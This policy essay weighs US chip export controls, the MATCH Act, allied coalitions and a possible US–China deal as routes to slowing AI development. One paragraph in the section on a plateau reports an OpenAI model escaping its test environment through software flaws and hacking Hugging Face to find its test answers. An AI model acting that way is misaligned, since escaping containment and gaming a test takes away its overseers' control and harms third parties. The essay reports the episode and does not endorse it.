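The second list would cover Chinese factories that make advanced chips, with the same exception for foreign owners. It would also cover any facility that belongs, or has ever belonged, to SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, or a Chinese toolmaker, even if it makes only simple chips. The controls on these facilities would be much broader, applying to any product that US export rules can cover, including spare parts. They would also apply to servicing, which the bill defines to include software updates, training, remote troubleshooting and maintenance advice.

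The bill would require officials to start negotiating with allies as soon as it became law. It applies to any friendly country that makes listed equipment, without naming the Netherlands or Japan. The table shows the timetable if the bill were signed on 31 December 2026.

| Time after signing | Date | What US officials must do |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 1 March 2027 | Give Congress the lists of equipment and factories |
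| 90 days | 31 March 2027 | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives for allies |
| 150 days | 30 May 2027 | Certify that all the allies have matched US controls, or name those that have not |
| 240 days | 28 August 2027 | Meet the same requirement, if they have used the single 90-day extension |
| 5 years | 31 December 2031 | Nothing further: the act expires |

To get the extension, officials would have to certify that an ally was taking concrete steps towards its own controls. They would also have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling, since Chinese factories could buy machines during the months of talks. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, had already warned in April that ASML planned to start shipping some DUV machines to China by the autumn, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Must Engage Dutch on Chip Tool Sales, House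 China Chair Warns* (2026).

If an ally did not match the controls in time, officials would have to impose them on exports from that country. They could claim authority over the machines, or restrict the American components that go into them. Cymer, for example, might have to stop supplying light sources for any ASML machine bound for China. Officials would also have to refuse licences for servicing the listed factories. They could lift the US rules once the ally adopted equivalent ones, but would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had significantly weakened its own.

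On this timetable the US controls would be in force by autumn 2027 and would still apply during a pause in 2028 or 2029. By then, a ban on new immersion machines would have begun to limit China's chip production. But at least under the March text, Congress would have to pass the law again if powerful AI arrived after 2031, so ChinaTalk overstates the controls' permanence when it calls them almost immutable.

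### Progress in Congress, and a softer rule on servicing

Members of both parties introduced the bill in the House on 2 April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Propose Crackdown on Chip Tool Sales to China* (2026) reported. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* (2026). Pete Ricketts, a Republican, leads the effort in the Senate and argues that China must not get advanced equipment for building its own chip industry.

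Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led several senators who pressed for this. By mid-July the bill was due to go into the Senate's version, together with two others on AI chips, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article republished by Banks's office.

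Support grew in November after a scandal over contacts between Nvidia's chief executive and a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" on limiting chip exports, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include all three bills. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days. Both chambers still had to pass it, and President Trump had to sign it. The White House has distanced itself from the MATCH Act. It described the act as Congress's initiative, a senior European official told reporters, according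 to 葉.

In one important change, negotiators replaced earlier versions' outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that ASML and other companies get US permission. *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* (2026), in the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية, calls this a limited win for the toolmakers. The March text also used licences, but it required officials to refuse them all. If the final law lets officials decide whether to grant licences, its effect will depend on the president.

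This could help or hurt a lead-spending plan. A president could let ASML keep servicing machines in Chinese factories, which would give the factories less reason to train their own technicians and copy parts, and then refuse every licence on the first day of a pause. But a president who wanted a trade agreement with China could keep granting licences, and the law would then do little to restrain China's existing factories.

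### Could toolmakers remove their American parts?

ASML and Tokyo Electron might try to escape US rules by using fewer American parts. This can work under the ordinary 25% threshold, but the US House of Representatives text would make it much harder because it counts any amount of controlled American content. It also covers any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made using US technology. To avoid that rule, a toolmaker would need chips designed and made without American software or factory equipment, which China is trying harder than any other country to develop.

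A toolmaker could still weaken Washington's practical hold by replacing American parts. If ASML bought all its DUV lasers from Gigaphoton, Washington would have to rely on fines and the threat of a denial order. Replacing Cymer's light source in EUV machines would take far longer, since no other company supplies a comparable one.

The satellite industry has tried something similar. In the 2000s the European company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it believed were free of controlled American parts, so that Chinese rockets could launch them. It gave up the business in 2013, after the US government found that an American supplier had sold it controlled parts without the right licences. Lithography machines contain far more parts than satellites do, so I would be surprised if a toolmaker managed to avoid controlled American parts before 2029.

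### Could Washington police servicing in China?

Some servicing would be easy to stop. Software updates, remote diagnosis and new parts come from ASML's own offices and suppliers, and the company keeps records of them. ASML also has American staff, subsidiaries and shareholders, so its managers could hardly hide a large programme of illegal repairs and would probably obey US law.

The local engineers at the Chinese factories are harder to control, and some already work for subcontractors, according to ChinaTalk. If they left to work for SMIC, American investigators could not question them or inspect the factory. ChinaTalk also says the bill is unclear on whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for machines that ASML is barred from working on, and expects the administration to enforce no more than it must. The March text seems stricter, since it bars any covered product from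 the listed factories, but officials would still have to find the shipments.

Punishment is also slow. The American disk-drive maker Seagate sold Huawei more than seven million drives between August 2020 and September 2021, in breach of the Huawei rule. The Commerce Department announced a $300 million penalty in April 2023, a year and a half after the last sale. On that schedule, a nine-month pause would end long before a company paid for breaking the rules during it. The law would have to work by deterrence, which is more effective against a multinational company than against a parts dealer in Shenzhen.

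### Could a government order its company to disobey?

European governments have resisted US export controls before. In 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. Western European governments told the companies to resume, and the administration withdrew the order a few months later, as ChinaTalk recounts. That September a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver seismic equipment meant for the Soviet Union. It ruled that the United States had no right to regulate a Dutch company's exports in this way.

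US pressure did succeed in a more recent case. When the United States restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, EU law forbade European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total and many others left Iran anyway, because they depended on American banks and customers. ASML would face a similar choice. China accounts for about 20% of its sales in 2026, but much of the rest comes from products it cannot build without American parts.

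ChinaTalk doubts that the MATCH Act would cause a repeat of the 1982 pipeline crisis. The 1982 order came with little consultation, and European leaders thought the pipeline vital to their energy security. The MATCH Act follows years of talks and mainly threatens the income of a few companies. Open defiance does seem unlikely, because a Dutch order to keep servicing machines in China would put the country's most valuable company at risk. But a government that resents the law could resist more quietly, such as by declining to investigate suspected violations.

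### What compulsion cannot obtain

A company can comply with US law by halting shipments and recalling its engineers, but some measures require the host government to act. Dutch customs officers can open a crate at Schiphol airport, and Japanese police can search an office in Tokyo, but American officials need permission to do either. Only the host government can use its own law to prosecute an employee who sells designs to a Chinese toolmaker, or quickly restrict a new product that US rules do not cover.

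A pause would make this help more valuable. Washington would need to know quickly whether Chinese factories were getting parts elsewhere, and ASML and Tokyo Electron would no longer see inside those factories after withdrawing their engineers. Allied intelligence services might fill some of the gap, but fines can't make them share what they find.

The MATCH Act starts with negotiation and allows US officials to drop the US rules for any country that adopts equivalent controls. If the Netherlands and Japan did so, their own officials would handle the daily work of licensing and inspection.

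## The view that the lead belongs to a coalition

If Dutch and Japanese officials have to enforce controls on China every day, their governments will probably want a say in what the controls are for. Some writers on AI policy think they should have one, arguing that several countries built the lead over China and can keep it only by working together, so Washington should treat its allies as partners instead of threatening their companies. Anthropic, for example, thinks a lead of 12 to 24 months may be possible if "the US and its allies" crack down on distillation and on evasion of export controls.

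Supporters of a coalition disagree about its purpose. Some want safer AI, others want democracies to host more data centres, and the US government wants secure supplies of minerals and chips. Whether the partners would help with a pause depends a good deal on which of these goals they had agreed to.

### Where allies appear in the plans

The *AI 2040* scenario includes a coalition in its Plan B, one of five options before the candidates in the 2028 presidential election. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, a summary for business readers, describes Plan B as a fight against China "with a US-led coalition". But one of the scenario's writers told readers that the alternatives to Plan A got less detail than the main story and end ambiguously, according to a discussion of the scenario with the AI Futures Project. They are therefore unlikely to specify who would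 join the coalition or on what terms.

Plan C, "Burn the Lead", requires less of other countries than Plan B, which probably depends on their doing more than they do now. Washington can regulate American companies without anyone's help, but it still needs the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to keep restricting China while those companies slow down.

In Marsh's version of Plan B, the United States works with any AI project willing to cooperate, which could include foreign ones, but the short description names no allied government. Marsh also wants a registry of the world's AI chips, and thinks US intelligence agencies could find most of them without foreign help because the data centres are large and run hot. Other countries could join the registry later. A published summary of Greenblatt's Plan B gives no method for securing its one to three years of lead time. If the lead starts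 at about a year, the government might have to add as much as two more. Tighter controls on chipmaking are the obvious way to extend the lead, but also the hardest for the United States to manage alone.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, discuss foreign suppliers openly, though they oppose building a commanding lead. They expect China to sabotage any American project that threatens to leave it far behind, and the United States to do the same to China. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If they are right, a large American lead would invite an attack on American data centres before anyone could use the extra time for safety work.

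The ally they worry about is Taiwan. They call the world's reliance on Taiwanese AI chips a strategic vulnerability, and report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion in the next decade above 10%. They argue that an invasion would hurt the West more than China, because China spends as much on its own chip industry every year as the US CHIPS Act provided in total. They want governments to subsidise advanced chip factories at home, which would reduce the dependence on Taiwan. But a factory in Arizona still needs Dutch lithography machines and Japanese photoresist.

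The table lists the main steps in these plans and the foreign help that each would need.

| Plan | Step | Foreign help needed | Do the authors mention it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's Plan B | Secure one to three years of lead | Tighter controls by all four countries, if the lead must grow | The summary mentions only the US government |
| Marsh's Plan B | Build a lead of at least a year | The same controls | The short description names no ally |
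| Marsh's chip registry | Locate the world's AI chips | Sales records and access to foreign data centres would help | Yes, but Marsh thinks the US could find most chips alone |
| *AI 2040*, Plan B | Hold China back | Controls, and perhaps intelligence | Yes, as a US-led coalition, according to SmarterX |
| *AI 2040*, Plan C | Regulate US companies | None | Not applicable |
| *AI 2040*, Plan C | Stay ahead of China meanwhile | Allies keep their existing controls | Short descriptions mention only US regulation |
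| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Make advanced chips at home | Dutch and Japanese machines and materials | Yes for the reliance on Taiwan |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Stop chip smuggling | Foreign customs and intelligence services | Yes, using nuclear export controls as a model |

### Would the allies simply go along?

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the scenario's writers confuse a shared interest with a bargain that each side has reason to keep. The United States and China may both fear uncontrolled AI and still disagree about who stays ahead or which military sites inspectors may enter. Friedman also thinks fear doesn't give a government abilities it lacked before, and he objects that the writers have America suddenly acquire China's power to direct industry and China become as open to auditors as America is.

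Friedman makes a similar complaint about everyone else. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, the European Union and the companies that make equipment or run data centres all have their own interests and leverage. Friedman expects them to bargain over sovereignty, access to technology, exemptions, security guarantees and shares of the industry's profits. Taiwan would probably want a firmer promise of military protection, and South Korea would probably want Samsung and SK Hynix to keep their factories in China.

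Friedman was criticising Plan A, the deal with China, and the objection changes when applied to a plan without such a deal. Plan A requires inspectors to account for about 99% of the world's AI compute, so a great many countries would have to open their data centres. A lead-spending plan mostly needs four governments to keep certain products and services out of China, which is a much smaller request. But under Plan A the two largest powers would both be pressing the allies to comply, whereas under a lead-spending plan China would be competing with Washington for the allies' lithography machines and memory chips. The four governments could therefore ask for more in return for their help than they could under Plan A.

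Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten calls Plan A a wish list rather than a prediction. The plan can therefore assume that the allies agree, but a government that followed it would have to offer them something in return. Mowshowitz, who did not write the scenario, addresses a related doubt about whether Canadian voters would let China build thousands of data centres in their country, and doesn't think this is an especially hard part of the problem if the economics work out. Money might well persuade Canada, but Taiwan needs defence against an invasion, and money would be a poor substitute for that.

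Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that countries sign agreements partly to limit what stronger countries can do to them afterwards, as with the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. An arrangement that only helps the United States and China use their power with better information would give smaller countries little reason to join. By that standard, a coalition has to bind the United States too.

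Friedman would start with narrow obligations, concessions that either side can reverse, outside arbiters and a notice period for anyone who wants to leave. Friedman suggests these for dealings with China, but a notice period would be especially useful among allies. If each member had to give a year's notice before dropping its controls, none could lawfully leave during a nine-month pause unless it had given notice before the pause began.

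### A joint project to build advanced AI

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes four institutions that build on one another and are linked by control of chips. Under the first, national regulation, companies would tell their government before training a very large model, and might later need its approval. Auditors would check data centres for secret training runs, and independent testers would examine each model before release.

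An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would then check that countries applied such rules properly. Under a third arrangement, the Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that passed these checks could import the most advanced AI chips. Belfield is encouraged by the small number of suppliers. Many steps in the AI supply chain have 1 to 3 manufacturers, whereas each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59.

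The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and AI companies train the largest models together at a few heavily guarded sites. The members would agree on a pilot project, run it, and increase their investment as they learned from it. They would then bring the remaining projects into the partnership, and finally make agreements with adversaries.

Allies would receive advanced chips and take part in a project few of them could afford alone. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 would need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce, and an investment of hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States would lead, but Belfield expects a joint project to be more legitimate than one run by a single country or by technology companies.

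Chips are an odd offer to these allies, however, because their own companies do most of the manufacturing. A Taiwanese negotiator could reasonably ask what Taiwan would get that it didn't already help to produce. The offer is more attractive to Canada or France, which buy AI chips and have much less power to withhold them. For the four chipmaking countries, access to the finished AI systems may be worth more, since none of them has a leading AI developer of its own.

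Belfield's partnership could support a slowdown. Once the members had brought their largest training runs into a single project, they could pause with one decision instead of restraining a dozen competing companies. Regulators with the power to approve training runs could also refuse them. The guarded sites would help protect the lead from theft. Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research institute. A company below that level probably can't stop organised criminals or dishonest employees, let alone a state.

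China might not see the partnership as a safety measure. Belfield thinks a joint project would be less adversarial than a national one, but Hendrycks and colleagues count an international consortium for developing AI as a form of the bid for monopoly they reject. A project that excluded China until its final phase would look to Beijing very much like such a bid. It would also put the most valuable targets for sabotage in a few known places.

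### A coalition to build data centres

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), warns that authoritarian countries may host the data centres that shape the future of AI. In 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute and the European Union less than 5%. South Korea makes most of the memory in AI data centres, but it had no large AI data centre publicly known to be operating.

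In a financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre over 12 years in each of ten countries, speed matters more than cheap power or tax breaks. A one-year delay costs an American site about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, while doubling the price of its electricity would cost $441 million. A typical project takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. If delays were as expensive in South Korea as in America, the extra 16 months would cost an investor roughly $700 million.

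Governments can shorten these waits by speeding up permits and connections to the electricity grid. As a coalition, they would also quickly approve one another's investments and coordinate industrial policy for critical minerals and other supplies that come mainly from outside the democracies. They would conduct joint safety and security research and adopt common standards for reporting AI incidents. All of this requires agreements between governments, but each would still decide what gets built on its own territory.

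South Korea could gain a lot from such an arrangement. The model leaves out the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, so it gives little idea of what would attract them. A plan to use the lead for a slowdown most needs the help of these three countries and South Korea.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues allow for a slowdown. They want the democracies to gain ground relative to their rivals, and they say the AI buildout as a whole doesn't need to accelerate. Common incident reports might help governments decide when to pause. But members would join largely for the data centres, and would object to a pause that left them idle. A 100-megawatt site with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so a nine-month shutdown would cost about $1.8 billion in revenue. Such a coalition would accept a rule far more easily if it stopped the training of new models but let companies keep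 serving customers.

Spreading data centres among allies would also make a pause harder to organise. Three-quarters of the compute is in the United States, so Washington can slow most of the industry by regulating domestic sites. If half the compute moved abroad, the host governments would have to help, especially where local companies owned the data centres.

### Pax Silica, the coalition that exists

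The US government started its own coalition in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *US Moves to Deepen Minerals Supply in AI Race With China* (2025) reports that it invited eight countries to a first meeting at the White House: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. Taiwan was not on the list. Ahram Online's *US launches pact for AI supply chains to face China*, an AFP report, lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel as signing the declaration with the United States. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the Netherlands and the Emirates attended but did not join the declaration.

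Pax Silica therefore began without the home governments of ASML and TSMC. US officials said that more countries would join.

The signatories committed themselves to little at the start. They open the *Pax Silica Declaration* by affirming a shared interest in prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and agreeing that reliable supply chains are indispensable. The State Department said it wanted to "unleash the economic potential of the new AI age". Ahram Online describes the American side as vague about practicalities, beyond a promise to cooperate on keeping supplies moving.

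The main benefit to allies is less dependence on China, especially for critical minerals. Some may also get computing power. An AI partnership statement on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs includes plans to expand access to AI compute, invest in new data centres and ease the flow of venture capital across borders. A country with few AI data centres might value the extra computing power, and the United States could provide some during a pause by giving allies time on chips that its companies were no longer using for training.

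Washington did not design Pax Silica to make joint decisions about AI development. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in Japan in October 2025 that the administration rejects "global governance of AI innovation" and prefers bilateral agreements, according to the American Institute of Physics. The United States had just made bilateral technology agreements with Japan and South Korea. Separate agreements let Washington offer each country different terms and give no ally a vote on what the others do. They also leave a future president without a common body through which to arrange a pause.

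For now, Pax Silica is a coalition for growing faster while relying less on Chinese supplies. A US president who wanted to slow AI development could still use the contacts it creates between officials who deal with chips, but would have to negotiate the export controls and the reasons for the pause separately.

### Allies as partners or as targets

The MATCH Act also begins with talks between Washington and its allies. In *New Momentum, Old Problems*, written shortly after the bill was introduced, Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argue that the bill would make those talks harder. The Netherlands and Japan have often restricted their toolmakers discreetly to avoid Chinese retaliation. A public American deadline would make such discretion impossible, and any new Dutch control would look like obedience to Washington.

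Benson and Linafelter cite the Netherlands' experience in 2025. That September, the United States extended its export controls to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, partly because of American pressure over the rule. China retaliated, and the resulting shortage of simple chips stopped production at Honda factories in Mexico. Washington later postponed the rule, after the Dutch had already angered China by supporting it.

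The United States may also lack the people to negotiate. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security has lost many of the experts who worked on earlier agreements with allies, and has cut its staff's contact with foreign governments. A separate bill would let the State, Defense and Energy Departments propose export rules, so allies might hear different demands from different agencies. Tariffs and American threats against the territory of a NATO member have made it even harder for European politicians to openly help the United States.

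Benson and Linafelter overstate the legal limits on the Dutch and Japanese governments when they write that neither can control products outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 42-country agreement on exports with military uses. Both governments introduced national controls on chipmaking tools in 2023, within a year of the American ones. The paper is right that new restrictions need approval at home, which takes time. European countries also issue their own export licences, so China can punish the Netherlands without confronting the whole European Union.

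CSIS also recommends that the United States sell China more critical technology to keep it dependent. In December 2025, China told its chip factories to buy at least half of their equipment from domestic suppliers, but Chinese lithography machines meet only about 1% of the country's needs. Dependence would help a plan to spend the lead only if someone cut off the supply, and by then the machines already sold would be running in Chinese factories. During a short pause, the plan would have to rely on cutting off parts and servicing. A government could follow Benson and Linafelter's advice on treating allies without following their advice on sales.

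### Slowness and vetoes

The main objection to a coalition is that it may take too long to build. Kokotajlo's median date for AI taking over AI research is the end of 2028, two years away. Belfield accepts that the four institutions could take "years or decades" to build, as the international system for nuclear energy did. If every member must agree, each can also delay the others while it bargains for something else. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus and includes Russia, which makes it nearly useless for new controls on China.

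Belfield answers that the work can proceed in small steps, some of which governments have already taken, and that each institution creates pressure to close the gaps in the next. This is only partly convincing, because a pilot project that begins in 2028 won't control anyone's frontier training runs in 2029. But a pause needs only part of the design. It could rely on controls on a fairly short list of machines, parts, services and memory, imposed by four governments with authority over most of the suppliers outside the United States. The Dutch and Japanese measures of 2023 suggest that allies can agree on controls that narrow in about a year.

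The danger of a veto depends on what happens when the members disagree. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies, including the Netherlands and Japan, coordinated their exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. Any member could block another member's sale of a listed product. A coalition on chips could work the same way, keeping its controls in force until every member agreed to loosen them. If the members instead had to renew the controls unanimously each year, any one of them could end the controls during a pause.

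CoCom's rules were informal, and companies sometimes broke them. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. A new coalition would have the same weakness. It could keep US rules in reserve to use against a member that cheated or demanded too much, though Benson and Linafelter would expect the threat to harm the talks.

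The decision to pause is separate from the decision to maintain export controls. Washington can order American companies to slow down without a coalition vote. The allies may still want something for giving up sales to China while the Americans use the time, such as access to existing models, a share in the safety research, or a say in when the pause ends. The United States could grant the first two without delaying any decision. Giving allies a say in when the pause ends would be much harder, because an American president would want to restart within days if Chinese developers were catching up faster than expected.

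## The view that a slowdown should rest on a deal with China

Some writers don't think a slowdown should depend on keeping chips and chipmaking tools from China, whether through US law or a coalition. Some of them agree that advanced AI could soon be very dangerous, but want the US to reach an agreement with China instead of trying to stay ahead of it. Others doubt that the controls work, or that the danger is close enough to justify them.

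### How a contested lead could end

Marsh, whose views most of the AI Futures Project's staff tentatively share, thinks a deal would at least halve the risk of a takeover by AI systems or by a small group of people, compared with a plan in which the US government builds a lead and then uses it up. When the lead runs out, the United States could use very powerful AI that it still controls to impose its will on China and everyone else, or it could hand control to AI systems that may not share its goals. China could see either of these coming and escalate, perhaps to a world war. The two countries could also still make a deal, but only after years in which each built chips that the other never counted.

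Sabotage would postpone this choice, but Marsh thinks it would gain much less time than an agreement and could plausibly start the same war. Daniel Kokotajlo said in August 2026, on a podcast from the legal affairs publication Lawfare, that China and Russia would have reason to fear that whoever controlled an American superintelligence would use it to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders.

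This argument applies mostly to plans that include sabotage. A president who slowed American companies and left Chinese ones alone would give Beijing less cause for alarm if Beijing believed the slowdown was real, but Beijing would have no way to check. The AI Futures Project wrote short scenarios for the plans without a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that negotiations fail in those scenarios because the United States won't let China verify American compliance.

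Supporters of a deal acknowledge that it would be risky. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if Plan A, the proposed US–China agreement, goes ahead. According to Friedman, the project's own analysis gives the agreement about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

### Controls and the room for a bargain

Two governments will sign a deal only if each expects to do better with it than without it. Negotiators call the outcome a party expects without a deal its BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. The room for a bargain is

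R = D − U − C

where D is the total value of a deal, U is what the United States expects without one, and C is what China expects. Suppose D is 100, U is 50 and C is 20. R is then 30, and any deal that gives China between 20 and 50 leaves both countries better off.

If tighter export controls lengthen the American lead, the United States has more time for safety work, so U rises to 70. C falls to 15, and R shrinks to 15. If the controls made racing look safe enough to raise U to 90, no deal could satisfy both sides.

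The same controls could also make a deal possible. If Chinese leaders expect to win and put C at 60, R starts at −10. If the controls persuaded them to lower C to 20, there would be room for a bargain even if U rose to 60. So the effect depends on which government is refusing a deal. Marsh makes this argument without the numbers, and is unsure whether export controls help or harm the prospects for a deal.

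Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe that time is on their side and don't take the risk of losing control of AI very seriously. They may change their minds once they see that American compute will keep the United States ahead. But he guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal, because it is winning. If so, controls mostly make the United States even less willing to agree to one.

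Export controls can also make a deal harder to verify, because smugglers hide chips from Chinese officials as well as American ones. Even if Beijing sincerely wanted to declare every chip in the country, it might be unable to find them all, and Washington would suspect a secret project. For this reason Kokotajlo thinks the controls have probably made cooperation less likely, and favors either enforcing them properly or repealing them. Marsh would consider keeping the controls on chipmaking equipment while allowing China to buy chips whose location can be verified.

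Friedman objects that verification cannot produce a deal if no terms are acceptable to both governments. Plan A would give China access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington would probably refuse. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Kokotajlo answers that the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but keep its lead in compute, and that diplomats could adjust the terms from there. Adjusting the terms would help diplomats divide the gains from a deal, but only if both governments already expected to gain from one.

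### A proposal for an international halt

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, propose a much stricter agreement. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt the most dangerous AI development, potentially for decades. The researchers think that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a US-China pact without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up.

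The agreement would limit training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses, known as FLOP. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone using more than 10²² would need approval and be monitored. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the upper limit. People could still use existing AI systems. Outside monitored data centres, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

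An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps half of that. Sixteen H100s would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but need four years to reach the ceiling. A few hidden racks would therefore pose little danger at first.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits over time. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), another MIRI paper, cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After 15 months at the slower rate, or four months at the faster one, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding the ceiling. The proposed halt therefore also restricts some AI research, which is harder to police than hardware. Barnett suggests keeping track of leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work.

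Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean giving up the American technological lead and that the political will for it doesn't yet exist, but they think racing is worse.

### If superintelligence is not near

In December 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip though not its best. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* defended the decision in February 2026. It starts from an argument by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman that chip policy depends largely on whether AI is heading for superintelligence or a long plateau. If superintelligence is close, delaying China for a few years could be decisive. The paper considers a plateau more likely, and argues that larger models were bringing only modest gains, that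 rival models had become hard to tell apart, and that strict controls would mainly give the world's biggest chip market to Chinese suppliers.

AI did not plateau in 2026. By July METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete on its own, had largely stopped publishing scores because its tests could no longer measure the best models. An OpenAI model broke out of a test environment through previously unknown software flaws and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers to its test. These events leave little support for a policy that assumes AI progress will stall, though neither shows when superintelligence will arrive. By the essay's own reasoning, faster progress is a reason for tighter controls.

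Its doubts about whether the controls work do not depend on a plateau. Brookings points out that the Chinese company Zhipu built a capable coding model, GLM-5, entirely on domestic chips. Yet the terms of the H200 licences would weaken any plan that relies on compute. They allow China to buy up to one chip for every two sold to American customers. In 2025 the AI Futures Project estimated that China had about one advanced chip for every five in the United States.

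### The costs of controls

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in mid-2025, doubts that the controls are wise even if very powerful AI is close. It says they have cost chip companies, including ASML, Samsung and SK Hynix, hundreds of billions of dollars, but gives no breakdown. That figure is hard to reconcile with ASML's €32.7 billion of sales in 2025 or with the current shortage of HBM. The companies do not lack customers, though they might have earned still more without the controls.

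The essay is more convincing about alliances. The United States acted first in October 2022, then drew in Japan and the Netherlands against their will, and nearly three years later both were still resisting some American rules. China retaliated by restricting rare earths and other minerals that manufacturers outside the United States also need. Leading American AI companies were also becoming more secretive, so allied governments were less able to judge how close those companies were to human-level AI. Washington would be asking these governments to help protect an American lead when they could not assess its size or purpose.

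Export controls also encourage China to depend less on foreign technology. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that China focuses on cheap models that anyone can download largely because of American export controls. These models give Chinese users capable AI and give the government more technological independence.

The Cairo Review essay's gravest warning is that Beijing might decide to attack Taiwan if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI using chips from TSMC. An American pause would weaken that motive only if China could see that it was happening. The essay also argues that worldwide safety rules are impossible without China, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. Chinese safety organisations presented a new joint network at a summit in Paris in February 2025, so American researchers had Chinese counterparts to work with.

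### Counting chips at a few factories

A deal with China would still need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Barnett argues that inspectors could count new chips at the factory far more easily than they could find chips already in use, because so few factories make advanced AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Secret sites may be hard to detect, and developers are learning to train one model across many small sites.

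Factory records would let inspectors check one company's figures against another's. Suppose each AI processor carries eight stacks of HBM. If memory makers deliver eight million stacks, about a million processors should leave the packaging lines. If the official registry lists only 900,000, inspectors would have to find out whether the other 100,000 were faulty or had gone elsewhere.

Chips could then report their own location. A server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 600 kilometres away. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because a thief who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. Until engineers can protect the key, inspectors would have to visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

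Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. One method is to account for the hours they run. A training run at MIRI's ceiling would take about 560,000 H100-hours, while a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million available each month. If inspectors could not account for 8% of a month's hours, the operator might have used them for a forbidden run.

Even small gaps in the chip count could matter. Barnett says that training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If the world had ten million and inspectors lost track of 1%, 100,000 would be missing. Kokotajlo replies that a secret project of that size would advance too slowly to overtake the legal ones, at least for a couple of years. His argument depends on the legal projects continuing, as they would at a moderate pace under Plan A but not under MIRI's halt.

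Under a deal, the four countries would therefore help the United States and China find out what chips everyone has, rather than decide which chips to deny China.

| Country | Job when denying China chips | Possible job under a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Block lithography machines, parts and servicing | Report where the machines are and how many wafers they could print |
| Japan | Block coating and etching tools | Record sales of tools and photoresist, as a check on factory output |
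| South Korea | Keep HBM out of China | Count memory stacks and name the buyers |
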